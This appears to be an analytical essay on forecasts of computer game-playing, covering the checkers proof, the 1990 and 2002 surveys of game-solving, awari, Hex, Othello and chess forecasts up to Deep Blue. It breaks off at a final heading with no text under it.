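The solution combined tables built backwards from the end of the game with a search forwards from the start. The complete ten-piece tables, finished in 2005, held 3.9 × 10^13 positions in 237 GB. Captures are compulsory, so pieces often come off the board quickly and many lines of play reach the tables early.

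A program called the proof-tree manager kept the top of the proof tree and sent positions to other computers to solve. The team gave it a published line of best play to start from. It solved the last position in that line first, then worked back towards the opening. Without this help, the program wasted a lot of time looking for the important lines.

Each solving computer ran two searches. In the final version, Chinook's alpha-beta search had about 15 seconds to estimate who was ahead, and sometimes found a forced win or loss. If that search did not settle the position, a proof-number search had 100 seconds to look for a proof.

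Proof-number search looks for the easiest way to prove a claim. If the program is trying to show that Black can win, for example, Black might have two possible moves, A with two White replies and B with eight. Black has to beat every reply, so A starts with a proof number of 2 and B with 8. Black needs only one winning move, so the program tries A first. If it finds that beating one of the replies to A means proving wins in at least ten further positions, A's number rises to 11 and the program switches to B. A position's proof number is the smallest of its moves' numbers when Black is to move, and their sum when White is. A second set of numbers measures how hard it would be to disprove the claim.

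This method had worked for Connect Four and Qubic, but Schaeffer and Lake found in 1996 that alpha-beta search usually did much better in checkers. Except when captures are available, the number of legal moves changes little from one position to the next, so counting replies gave the program little guidance. It sometimes searched very deep lines when a simpler solution existed. Schaeffer and Lake wrote that the method needed a better way to choose which lines to search.

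*Solving Checkers*, a 2005 paper by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, described a proof manager that set its initial proof numbers using Chinook's estimate of who was ahead and treated positions where both sides had kings as harder. It postponed difficult proofs by first accepting any advantage of at least 1.25 men as a probable win and outlining the proof on that basis. It then raised the threshold in small steps until every probable win was proven.

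The team tested the method on the White Doctor, a difficult opening for Black. The outline took one month, but turning it into a proof took more than a year. Most of the work went into positions that experts would consider finished, because the losing side could keep giving away pieces to delay reaching the endgame tables. In August 2004 the team thought the proof was complete, then discovered that the proof left out some positions where one side was seven or more men ahead, the kind that the 2003 estimate had excluded. Fixing this took until January 2005.

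The team also developed a way to prevent errors caused by repeated positions, which count as draws. A saved result might depend on the moves that led to it, so it could be wrong if reused after different moves. The tables needed checking too, because an independent computation had revealed a few thousand wrong results in Chinook's older tables, which had passed all the team's own tests.

### From 50 openings to 19

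Tournament games begin with one of 174 three-ply openings, chosen at random. After solving the White Doctor opening, the team expected to need to solve roughly 50 of them to solve the starting position. Schaeffer (2005) named computing resources as the only remaining obstacle, and *Solving Checkers* said that with enough resources the game could be solved within a year.

The White Doctor proof used 841,810 searches, each with up to 125 seconds for its two stages, or about 3.3 machine-years in total. At that rate, fifty openings would take 167 machine-years, and the team had been using an average of seven processors. They expected later openings to take less computing time, because different openings can lead to the same positions and because they planned to build part of the 11-piece tables.

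In the end, 19 openings were enough for the proof. Black has seven possible first moves, and the team had to show that at least one draws and none wins.

- For one first move, they found a Black answer to each of White's seven replies, which took seven openings.
- For five others, they found a White reply that forces Black to capture, so each took only one opening.
- For the last, the reply that forces a capture looked bad for White. They chose another reply and had to cover all seven of Black's continuations.

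Neither the White Doctor nor another opening that the University of Alberta announced as solved in July 2006 was among the 19 openings, so at least two of the solved openings were unnecessary for the result.

The 19 openings took 15.1 million searches, or about 800,000 each, only slightly fewer than the White Doctor took, so the saving came from needing fewer openings. The time limits were 15 seconds for the first stage of a search and 100 for the second. If no search ran over its limit, the total was at most about 55 machine-years, which fits the team's report that they used an average of 50 computers over the final year. If they had needed 50 openings, with the same computing time for each, those computers would have taken nearly three years.

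The proof came 27 months after the White Doctor result, later than the one-year forecast, even though the number of openings was much smaller. The forecast assumed enough machines would be available, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but its error about the size of the proof partly cancelled its error about the effort required.

On 1 March 2007 the team promised "exciting news in the next few months". The University of Alberta's news page dates the solution to 29 April, but the team kept the result quiet while a journal considered their paper. In July they announced that checkers was a draw. The March forecast was much easier to make than the earlier ones because the team could by then see how much of the proof was left.

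### What each estimate counted

The estimates of the problem's size are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^20 | 1996 | All arrangements of 1 to 24 pieces, including many that no game can reach |
| 10^18 | 1996 | Arrangements left after removing very uneven positions and those with too many kings |
| 10^9 | 1996 | Positions in the smallest possible proof, taken as the square root of 10^18 |
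| 1.46 × 10^14 | 2003 | Positions likely to matter, under stricter limits on pieces and kings |
| 3.9 × 10^13 | 2005 | Positions solved in the ten-piece tables |
| 10^14 | 2007 | Positions visited by the forward search, including repeat visits |

The 2003 estimate came close to the final 10^14 partly by luck. The estimate counts distinct positions, while the 10^14 counts visits, many of them to the same positions or to lopsided ones outside the estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* makes a similar comparison when it says that Schaeffer evaluated only 10^14 of the 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The 10^14 also leaves out the work of building the tables.

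The best comparison for the 10^9 in the 1996 paper would be the size of the finished proof, but the team stored only the top part, about 10^7 positions, and recomputed the rest on request. They said the whole proof would fill many tens of terabytes. At 10 to 20 bytes per position, that is at least a trillion positions, more than a thousand times the 1996 paper's best case.

The amount of searching was larger again, at about 100,000 times the 10^9 best case, or about 4,500 times the square root of 5 × 10^20. The second ratio is fairly close to the factor of ten thousand for Othello, which was also based on a count of the whole game. Two games are too few to establish a rule, especially since the checkers search relied on such large tables.

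### How much came from hardware

The 1996 forecast would still have been wrong with the 2007 method. If computing power doubled every 18 months, machines were about 100 times slower ten years before the final search. The search took 55 machine-years, so it would have taken about 5,500 on the older machines, or more than 27 years on 200 processors, the most the project ever used at once. The computers would also have needed fast access to 237 GB of tables, and only a few years earlier 1 GB disks had been new and very expensive.

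Disk access remained the main limit in 2005, so a forecast based on processor speed alone would have followed the wrong trend. Schaeffer and Lake had illustrated the size of the problem with a program that solved 10^6 positions a second. Nine years later, each solver was examining only about 10^5 a second, and its processor was rarely more than 10% busy. The team could easily get more processor time, but each machine also needed 300 GB of local disk because reading the tables over a network was too slow.

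Better methods also greatly reduced the computation needed. The team estimated that an ideal alpha-beta search without tables would visit about 10^21 positions, and Schaeffer's slides give 10^23 or more. Even the lower figure is ten million times the work of the actual search, equal to 35 years of hardware growth at an 18-month doubling time. This comparison overstates how much new ideas contributed after 1996, because Schaeffer and Lake had already planned to combine search with tables.

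Murray Campbell, one of the creators of the chess program Deep Blue, gave a more modest estimate when the proof was published. He thought that without the team's ideas, technology alone would have taken "a number of years" longer to solve checkers.

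## Forecasts made for many games at once in 1990 and 2002

People tend to remember forecasts that failed badly, like Bellman's for checkers, so a collection of famous forecasts probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. Two surveys reduce this bias because their lists of games were chosen before anyone knew the results. In 1990, Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg predicted how strong the best programs at 15 games would be in 2000. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) made similar predictions for 2010.

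Both surveys put each game in one of five classes: solved, over champion (clearly better than the best human), world champion (about equal to the best human), grand master and amateur. Hsu defines grand master loosely, as beating most human players. In both surveys, the forecasters considered methods and how much work people were putting into each game, as well as computing power. They ranked Chinese chess below chess, for example, mainly because fewer people were working on it.

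### The forecasts for 2000

Allis reprinted the 1990 table in 1994. In the scores below, "early" means the forecasters expected the result too soon, and "late" would mean programs did better than predicted. Several scores rely on Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), which rates checkers, Othello and Scrabble programs above the best humans, and chess and backgammon programs about level with the world champions.

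| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | solved | solved in 1988 | right |
| Qubic | solved | solved in 1980 | right |
| Go-moku | solved | solved in 1992 | right |
| Nine men's morris | solved | solved in 1993 | right |
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | early |
| Checkers | over champion | above the best humans | right |
| Othello | over champion | program beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 | right |
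| Scrabble | over champion | above the best humans | right |
| Backgammon | over champion | level with the champion | early |
| Renju | over champion | depends on the rules | unclear |
| Chess | world champion | level with the champion | right |
| Draughts (10 × 10) | world champion | probably below the champion | probably early |
| Chinese chess | grand master | professional 7-dan level by 2007, uncertain in 2000 | unclear |
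| Bridge | grand master | probably below grand master | probably early |
| Go | amateur | amateur | right |

Hsu's copy of the table also has an entry for go on a 9 × 9 board, but Allis's has only one entry for go.

Two of the correct entries were not really forecasts. The forecasters already knew that Connect Four had been solved, and Qubic had been solved ten years earlier, though they didn't know it.

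The entry for renju, a version of go-moku with extra restrictions on the first player, has a target error. Allis explained that the forecast of "over champion" was a compromise between two versions of the game. He expected researchers to solve the version without the special opening rules, which they did in 2000, but expected programs to reach only grand-master strength under the rules that professionals use.

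The scores for draughts and bridge are less certain. Schaeffer's list of successes includes neither game, and the best draughts program had ranked only about 40th in the world when Allis wrote in 1994. Allis already thought the bridge entry was optimistic, and the 2002 survey forecast the same level for 2010.

### The forecasts for 2010

*Games solved* (Hsu, 2013) reproduces the second table, which drops the games already solved and adds shogi (Japanese chess), Hex, and two modern board games, Amazons and Lines of Action.

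| Game | Forecast for 2010 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | right |
| Checkers | solved | solved in 2007 | right |
| Othello | solved | solved in 2023 | early |
| Chess | over champion | above the champion | right |
| Scrabble | over champion | already there by 2001 | right |
| Backgammon | over champion | level with the champion in 2001, and improving | probably right |
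| Draughts (10 × 10) | over champion | little evidence | unclear |
| Lines of Action | over champion | little evidence | unclear |
| Chinese chess | world champion | professional 7-dan level in 2007 | probably early |
| Hex | world champion | humans still better on large boards | probably early |
| Go (9 × 9) | world champion | little evidence | unclear |
| Amazons | world champion | little evidence | unclear |
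| Shogi | grand master | program beat a woman professional in 2010 | right |
| Bridge | grand master | little evidence | unclear |
| Go (19 × 19) | amateur | amateur 1-dan | right |

The Hex score depends on the size of the board. According to Tabletopia's *Hex (board game)*, a program first beat a top human on a 19 × 19 board in 2019, but people often play on 11 × 11, which was easier for programs.

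Across both tables, 16 entries are right or probably right, seven are early or probably early, and seven are unclear. Five of the 16 were already true when the forecasts were made: Connect Four and Qubic in 1990, Scrabble in 2002, and amateur-level go both times. Excluding those five and the unclear entries, 11 of 18 forecasts (61%) were right or probably right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 80%. The real uncertainty is larger because several games appear in both tables and van den Herik worked on both.

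All seven incorrect forecasts were too early, partly because of how the tables were designed. A forecast could be too late only if programs reached a higher class than predicted before the deadline. For a game already in the "over champion" class, programs would have had to solve it.

### Sorting games by size

The 2002 survey also divided games into four groups, by state-space size and game-tree size, to try to explain which ones researchers could solve. The examples come from Hsu and from Scheuring (2010), in *Solved Games (I)*.

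| State space | Game tree | Expected route to a solution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | any method | Connect Four, Qubic |
| small | large | brute force, such as tables of every position | nine men's morris, awari |
| large | small | knowledge of the game, such as searching only for threats | go-moku, renju |
| large | large | none at the time | chess, shogi, go |

The groups describe the solved games fairly well, and chess and go remain unsolved in 2026. But the scheme has no numerical boundaries between groups, so it is hard to test on a medium-sized game like Othello.

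Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that decision complexity matters more than state-space size, but sources define decision complexity differently. Heule and Rothkrantz describe it as the number of decisions needed to store a solution. That number obviously matters, but a forecaster usually can't know it until someone solves the game. Hsu uses the term to mean game-tree size, which forecasters can estimate in advance.

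The games solved since the survey provide a small test of Hsu's version. Among the unsolved games whose sizes Hsu lists, awari, checkers and Othello had the smallest state spaces, from smallest to largest, and researchers solved them in that order. Game-tree size predicted the order slightly less well. By that measure, checkers is slightly smaller than awari, and 10 × 10 draughts (10^54) is smaller than Othello (10^58), but awari was solved before checkers, and draughts was still unsolved at the end of 2023. Three solutions are too few to show that state-space size is the better guide, but they don't support the survey's claim.

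Go-moku would not have looked easy by either measure. Its state space has about 10^105 positions, and even an ideal alpha-beta search would visit about 10^35 positions. Allis solved the basic version with search trees totalling 5.3 million positions, in 11.9 days of processor time.

This was possible because a player who threatens to make five in a row forces the opponent to reply. Allis's program checked whether Black could win by a series of such threats if White passed. If so, White had to play on a square that could interfere with the series, and the program could ignore the rest of the board. It then tried White's possible defences one by one. Whenever Black still had a winning series, the program ruled out any remaining defence that could not interfere with the new series. In one example, this reduced White's options to 19 of the board's 225 squares.

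The 2002 survey's third conclusion was that games are easier to solve when the first player has a strong initiative. That conclusion fits this case better than either measure of size does.

### The limit for brute force

The surveys also estimated how many positions a computer could enumerate, which is much closer to extrapolating computing power. Allis put the limit at about 10^11 in 1994. According to Scheuring, the 2002 survey gave the same figure for 2000 and predicted that it would rise to 10^13. If that forecast was for 2010, like the survey's table, the limit would have to double every 18 months.

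The limit was too low from the start. By June 2003 the checkers team had built tables of 1.3 × 10^13 positions, about 30 times what this trend would give for that year. The growth rate was more accurate. If the checkers tables had doubled in size every eighteen months from 2003, they would have reached about 2 × 10^15 positions in 2014. That year Geoffrey Irving used a Cray supercomputer to solve Pentago, which has 3 × 10^15 positions by Müller's figures. The comparison is rough because the machines were very different and some games need more work per position than others.

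By 2025, Böck had built a complete Connect Four table using one processor core. Allis had estimated that the game has 10^14 positions, a thousand times the 1994 limit.

### Awari: the hardware was ready first

In awari, two players move 48 stones around 12 pits and try to capture the most. Captured stones never return to the board, so a program can solve every position with one stone, then two, and so on up to 48, much as chess programs build tablebases one piece at a time.

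Allis's estimate of 10^12 positions was very close to the true number, 889,063,398,406. John Romein and Henri Bal computed the best move and final score for every position and found that the starting position is a draw.

Storing the results was harder than in checkers because the table had to record the difference in captured stones, not just a win, loss or draw. Romein and Bal's 144 processors had a total of 72 GB of memory, or about 0.65 bits per position, so the program had to keep much of its data on disk. When a processor needed data that another held, the program sent the work to that other processor instead of copying the data.

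The 1990 forecast for awari was two years early, probably mainly because no one made the effort to solve the game sooner. Awari has 8.9 × 10^11 positions, a little over three doublings above the limit of 10^11 that Allis gave in 1994. At 18 months per doubling, the computation would have become feasible around 1999, or even sooner if Allis's limit was too low, as the checkers tables suggest. Allis had also suggested a method that needed less computing, which combined endgame tables with a search from the starting position, as in the solution of nine men's morris. Romein and Bal instead solved every position, which took more computing but gave a strong solution.

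### Hex: a forecast that depended on a breakthrough

The first player can always win at Hex, but the proof of this does not give the winning moves. In 2002 van den Herik and colleagues thought that nobody would find them for an 8 × 8 board without fundamental breakthroughs. Seven years later, Henderson, Arneson and Hayward reported in *Solving 8x8 Hex* that they had computed the result of every possible opening move in less than two weeks.

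Faster hardware accounts for little of this. Each cell can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, so going from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 adds 15 cells and multiplies the number of arrangements by 3^15, or about 14 million. Matching that increase would take 24 doublings of computing power, or 36 years at 18 months each. Researchers had solved every 7 × 7 opening in 2003, so a forecast based on the number of arrangements would have put the 8 × 8 solution at about 2039. Even if the work grew only with the square root of that number, the forecast would have been 2021.

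Much of the reduction in computation came from recognising a win before the stones connect. If two of White's stones share two empty neighbouring cells, Black cannot keep them apart, because White can answer a move in one cell by playing in the other. A program can combine small guaranteed links like this into larger ones until they join two sides of the board. *Solving 7×7 Hex* (Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) used these links, called virtual connections, to solve the smaller board.

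The same links reduce the number of moves to search. If White threatens to complete a connection in several ways, each threat depends on a particular set of cells. Black must play in a cell shared by all of those sets, because any other move leaves at least one threat intact. The program can therefore skip all other moves.

According to *Solving Hex*, by Arneson, Hayward and Henderson, the 2009 solver also used about 250 local patterns to find inferior cells. The program can skip these cells because they either cannot affect the result or are never better than a neighbouring cell.

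A later solver used a version of proof-number search that concentrates on the most promising moves. Henderson's *Playing and Solving the Game of Hex* reports that this solver needed only 31 hours to solve all the 8 × 8 openings. Most 9 × 9 openings took between one and 25 days each.

It's debatable whether the 2002 forecast was wrong. It gave no date, and Henderson and colleagues presented their methods as the breakthroughs it had called for. But by Allis's definition, a weak solution needs only one winning opening with a complete strategy. Müller credits Jing Yang with solving the central 8 × 8 opening by hand in 2002, the year the survey came out. A weak solution for the 8 × 8 board was therefore within reach almost immediately, without any growth in computing power.

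### Othello: too early and too pessimistic

Allis's forecast for Othello differed sharply from the one in the 2002 survey, even though van den Herik had supervised his thesis. In 1994 Allis called the chance of a solution in the near future "extremely remote". He thought that there were too many positions to enumerate and too many lines of play to search, that endgame tables would not help, and that there were no sudden wins to exploit as in go-moku. The survey predicted a solution by 2010.

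Takizawa solved the game in 2023 with the kind of forward search that Allis had ruled out. Othello starts with four discs and 60 empty squares. Müller describes three stages:

1. A strong evaluation function estimated the result of every legal position with 50 squares still empty. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of these positions, enough to prove that the game is a draw if each result could be confirmed.
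2. A search from those positions produced about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.
3. Edax, an existing Othello program, solved these positions on three supercomputers.

The first stage could leave out most positions because, as in checkers, the proof needed only one good move at each turn of the side trying not to lose. A bad guess about a position's result would have forced Takizawa to search more positions, but it could not have made the proof wrong.

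Müller listed Othello as solved the following month. The result depends on Edax being correct, so a fully independent check would need a different program to repeat the searches. This is worth doing, because a separate program that checked Allis's go-moku solution found missing data and a bug, and Allis had to fix both before the solution passed.

Much of the progress since 1994 could have come from hardware. According to Allis, strong programs at that time could work out the result of an Othello game with about 24 empty squares left, 12 fewer than in Takizawa's final stage. With ten choices per turn, an ideal alpha-beta search must do a million times as much work to search 12 plies deeper. That is 20 doublings of computing power, which would take 30 years at 18 months each, or until 2024. Takizawa's final stage averaged roughly 700 million positions per search, which would take about a minute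 on a processor that examines ten million a second. The close match between 2024 and the actual date is partly luck, since Othello programs also improved over those years.

The forecast date of 2010 was 13 years too early, a gap of nearly nine doublings in computing power. A team using 2010 machines would have needed about 400 times as many as Takizawa used, or a method that searched about 1/400 as many positions.

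Forecasters could have got very different dates from the two published sizes of the game. The number of positions Takizawa searched was between the square roots of those sizes, which are 10^14 for the state space and 10^29 for the game tree. The larger square root exceeds the number of positions in the game. If the number of machines stayed the same and computing power doubled every 18 months, a search of 10^14 positions would have been possible in 2003, and one of 10^29 would not be possible until about 2078.

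## Chess: predicting when a computer would beat the world champion

A program can beat the world chess champion without solving chess, so the number of positions in the game doesn't help much in predicting when one will. Forecasters needed to know how well a program would play at a given computing speed, and nobody had measured this until the late 1970s. Earlier forecasts relied on impressions of how research was going, and the most famous one was off by 30 years.

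### Forecasts without a measured trend

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon had written the speech with Allen Newell, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they based the forecast on what programs could already do and how fast research was moving. One program proved mathematical theorems, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. They did not cite growth in computing power as a reason for the ten-year date.

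No computer program followed all the rules of chess until 1958, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). (Feng-hsiung Hsu designed chess computers and is not the Hsu who listed the sizes of games.) A program first played as well as an average tournament player, whose rating is about 1500, eight years later. When Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast expired in 1967, programs were still more than a thousand rating points below the champion.

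Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, wrote that chess machines reached the champion's level after a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore, or about 23 doublings. To fit these into the ten years predicted in 1957, computing power would have had to double every five months. At 18 months per doubling, they would have taken 35 years, until 1992. Nobody could have made this calculation in 1957, because nobody knew how much search a champion-level program would need.

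Simon never disowned the forecast. In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the speech's four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The chess prediction, at least, is hard to describe as highly successful.

The second well-known forecast began at a party in Edinburgh in 1968. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, lost a game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, and told him that a program would beat him within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls betting £500, more than half a year's salary, that this would not happen. Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, immediately took half the bet. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, joined later and wanted to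 shorten the deadline to five years. By about 1974 the total had reached £1,250.

Neither side had a trend to base a prediction on. McCarthy was confident in his field, and Levy had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier. In 1978 Levy played the deciding match against Chess 4.7, which ran on a powerful mainframe, and won 3.5 to 1.5. He made slow moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. He lost only once, when he chose to play a sharp, tactical game.

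McCarthy paid up and wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him. Progress had instead come from brute force, meaning programs that knew little about chess but searched a huge number of positions. McCarthy's forecast was an algorithm error, since the methods he was counting on never arrived. Brute force took 11 years longer to beat Levy, when the chess machine Deep Thought won 4–0 in December 1989.

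Levy won the bet, but his long-term forecast was no better than McCarthy's. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes remarks he made six years before a 1979 interview, in which he doubted that a program would become an International Master before 2000. He added that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters.

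### What an extra ply was worth

In 1978 Monty Newborn, who organised computer chess tournaments, compared the number of positions that programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results. He suggested that doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points. But the faster programs might also have been better written, so the comparison could not separate the effect of speed from the effect of better programming.

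Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much stronger his chess machine, Belle, became when it searched deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes his experiment, published in 1982, in which Belle played copies of itself that were identical except that one side searched one ply deeper. Over five matches of 20 games, covering depths from three to eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In a second experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon had every version from four to nine plies play every other version. Over those 300 games, each extra ply added an average of 217 points.

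The gains were nearly constant, which surprised people who expected deeper search to help less and less. In November 1981, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reported Thompson's view that brute force might have hit a "brick wall". A month later, *Limitations of brute-force programs* (jim, 1981) put the theoretical limit for one program at about 13 plies, using some 400,000 processors. Within nine years, the Deep Thought team was planning to reach 14 or 15 plies with a thousand chips.

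To turn Thompson's result into a date, a forecaster also needs the branching factor, the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work, which is about six for chess with alpha-beta search. If G is the gain per ply, b the branching factor and D the doubling time, then

years needed = (rating gap / G) × log2(b) × D

Belle reached a US rating of 2200, the level of a national master, in 1983. Kasparov's record was about 2900 on the same scale, a gap of 700 points. Each extra ply of search adds 246 points, so a program would need 2.8 more plies to close the gap, which means searching about 160 times as fast. That takes 7.4 doublings, or 11 years if speed doubles every 18 months, which gives a predicted date of 1994.

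The date is quite sensitive to the gain per ply. The last row uses the round figure of 200 points that Hsu and colleagues gave in 1990.

| Points per ply | Speed-up needed | Date, doubling every 18 months | Date, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 160 times | 1994 | 1998 |
| 217 | 320 times | 1996 | 2000 |
| 200 | 530 times | 1997 | 2001 |

These dates are a reconstruction, and Kasparov set his record after 1983. Even so, someone with Thompson's numbers and a rough idea of hardware growth could have come within four years of the right date, 14 years in advance. The same method works for Levy, who put his own rating in 1978 at about 2510 on the US scale. At 246 points per ply and 18 months per doubling, a machine would have caught up with him in 1988, a year before he lost to Deep Thought. He had stopped playing competitively by then, which probably made him easier to beat.

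Thompson's figure came from too few games to be precise. A lead of 246 points corresponds to scoring about 80%, or 16 points out of 20. Even with all 100 games combined, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from roughly 170 to 350 points per ply. Heinz reanalysed the self-play experiments published up to 1997 and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gain reliably. Later experiments with other programs mostly gave about 200 points per ply, which supports Thompson's figure somewhat, but they also had too few games.

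### The dated forecasts

Levy made the best-known extrapolation in a 1986 article, "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" He plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend to the world champion's level, which gave 1994. Phelps and Whitley (1993) report this result from a book Levy wrote with Newborn, in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* Because Levy extrapolated ratings over time, the trend included the effects of better programming and bigger budgets as well as faster hardware.

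The same book includes a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. Their median answer was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding those who gave no finite date. In March of that year, Keene (1989) reported in *Computer slayer* that Hans Berliner, whose group built the chess machine Hitech, expected computers to outplay the champion within four years.

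The errors below are measured from May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match.

| Made | Forecaster | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1986 | Levy, from the trend in ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Hans Berliner | by 1993 | 4 years early |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 2 years early |
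| 1989 | Median of 43 experts | about 2000 | about 3 years late |
| 1989 | Robert Hyatt | 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Levy, when surveyed | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Levy made two forecasts, three years apart. The first, from his graph, was off by only three years. The second, which he gave in the survey, was 20 years later than the date from the graph. He had spent two decades beating programs by exploiting their weaknesses, and he may have given that experience more weight than the trend.

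Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, also revised his forecast in the wrong direction. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on one problem: how a program should judge a passed pawn with no other pawns to protect it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and his program could not search deeply enough to determine which would happen. He concluded that the solution was further off than most people had thought.

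In *Checkers*, a paper from about 1991, Schaeffer made a similar argument based on his own checkers program, Chinook. It searched at least 15 plies ahead but still lost to the best humans because of moves whose consequences lay beyond that depth. He expected the same in chess and doubted that anyone would successfully challenge Kasparov that decade. Both men were right about the weaknesses but wrong to assume that programmers would have to fix them before a machine could win.

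Kasparov made the same kind of mistake. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

Some of the disagreement was about what counted as beating the champion. When readers of the 1993 newsgroup gave their own dates, Don Wedding asked whether "defeat" meant one game or a whole match, and predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue in 1996 and a match in 1997. Another reader, Paul Rubin, thought that no champion would agree to a match after losing a game, but Kasparov agreed to one within about a year.

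### The Deep Thought team's forecast

Hsu and colleagues used the relation between speed and rating most explicitly. In 1990 Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and had a performance rating of just over 2600. Three of its four creators had joined IBM, where they planned a machine with a thousand custom chips that would search a billion positions a second.

The new machine would be 1,300 times as fast, enough to search four plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, it would gain 800 points and reach 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's record. The team believed that speed alone would make it a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

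Kasparov accepted that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the very best players could prepare for a computer's particular weaknesses.

The new machine, Deep Blue, took much longer than planned. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in February 1996 after losing the first game. In the rematch, Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed, and won 3.5–2.5.

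Deep Blue's result was also worse than the formula predicts for that speed. Going from 750,000 positions a second to 200 million adds 3.1 plies, or about 620 rating points. This would put Deep Blue about 320 points above Kasparov, with an expected score of more than five match points out of six. Its actual score corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points.

Six games are too few to measure the difference in strength between Deep Blue and Kasparov well. World championship matches have lasted between 16 and 48 games. A rough 95% confidence interval puts Deep Blue between 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov and 310 points stronger. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, which is a weaker claim than calling it the best. The score was level before the last game, in which Kasparov fell into an opening trap. If he had won that game, every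 forecast error in the table would be measured from a later date.

### Two errors that partly cancelled

If Deep Blue was about 60 points stronger than Kasparov, it was about 360 points stronger than Deep Thought, a gain of 45 points per doubling over eight doublings of speed. The team's figure of 200 points per ply implies 77 points per doubling, and Newborn's estimate was 100. Some of the gain came from chess knowledge the team added, so speed alone probably contributed less than 45 points per doubling.

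One likely reason is that deeper search brings smaller gains. Heinz tested this with the commercial program Fritz 6, using 1,050 to 3,000 games per match, far more than in earlier experiments. Searching seven plies instead of six added 169 points, but searching 12 instead of 11 added only 84. The deeper version kept losing about 11% of its games, while its wins increasingly turned into draws. Thompson's experiments stopped at nine plies, so they mostly covered the range where the gains were still large.

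One contributor to a newsgroup thread with Uski assumed diminishing rather than constant gains, in a table where each doubling of speed added roughly 10% less than the one before. The table gives only about 120 points for an increase from Deep Thought's speed to 64 million positions a second, and the contributor thought that beating Kasparov could be tough. This was too pessimistic, but the numbers were meant as an illustration and had not been measured.

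Self-play results may also overstate how much speed helps against people. Two copies of a program share the same knowledge and blind spots, so the one that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more. A human opponent can aim for positions that the program misjudges at any depth it can reach, as Levy did in 1978. Michie was still recommending such "computer-hostile" play in 1989. The evidence for this effect is mostly anecdotal, and the 1997 match was too short to show how much it mattered. Schaeffer had thought that Kasparov would do well over 24 games if he waited patiently for mistakes, but nobody tested this.

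On its own, the smaller gain from speed would have delayed the win. But search speed doubled about every 13 months from August 1988 to May 1997, faster than Moore's law. At 18 months per doubling, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have arrived in late 2000, close to the median date in the 1989 survey.

The faster growth came from custom chips and IBM's money. The team had built its first chess machine from parts worth $1,000 at most, and started Deep Thought with about $5,000. IBM then employed several full-time staff for years and paid for a new chip design and help from grandmasters. A forecaster using the price of ordinary computers would have missed this.

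Steady progress in computer chess up to 1989 may have helped bring in the IBM money that kept that progress going. At a 1984 conference, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the goal seemed within reach only after Hitech and Deep Thought had beaten grandmasters, and the prospect of recognition then attracted IBM.

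This may be why a simple trend in ratings did so well. Hsu and colleagues report that the best programs passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and that Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year throughout. Extending that trend gives 2900 in 1997, without any assumption about plies or hardware. Such a trend is easy to find once the answer is known, and Levy's choice of data gave 1994. But ratings can rise steadily while the gain per doubling falls, if speed or programming improves quickly enough to compensate.

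### Whether the agreement was earned

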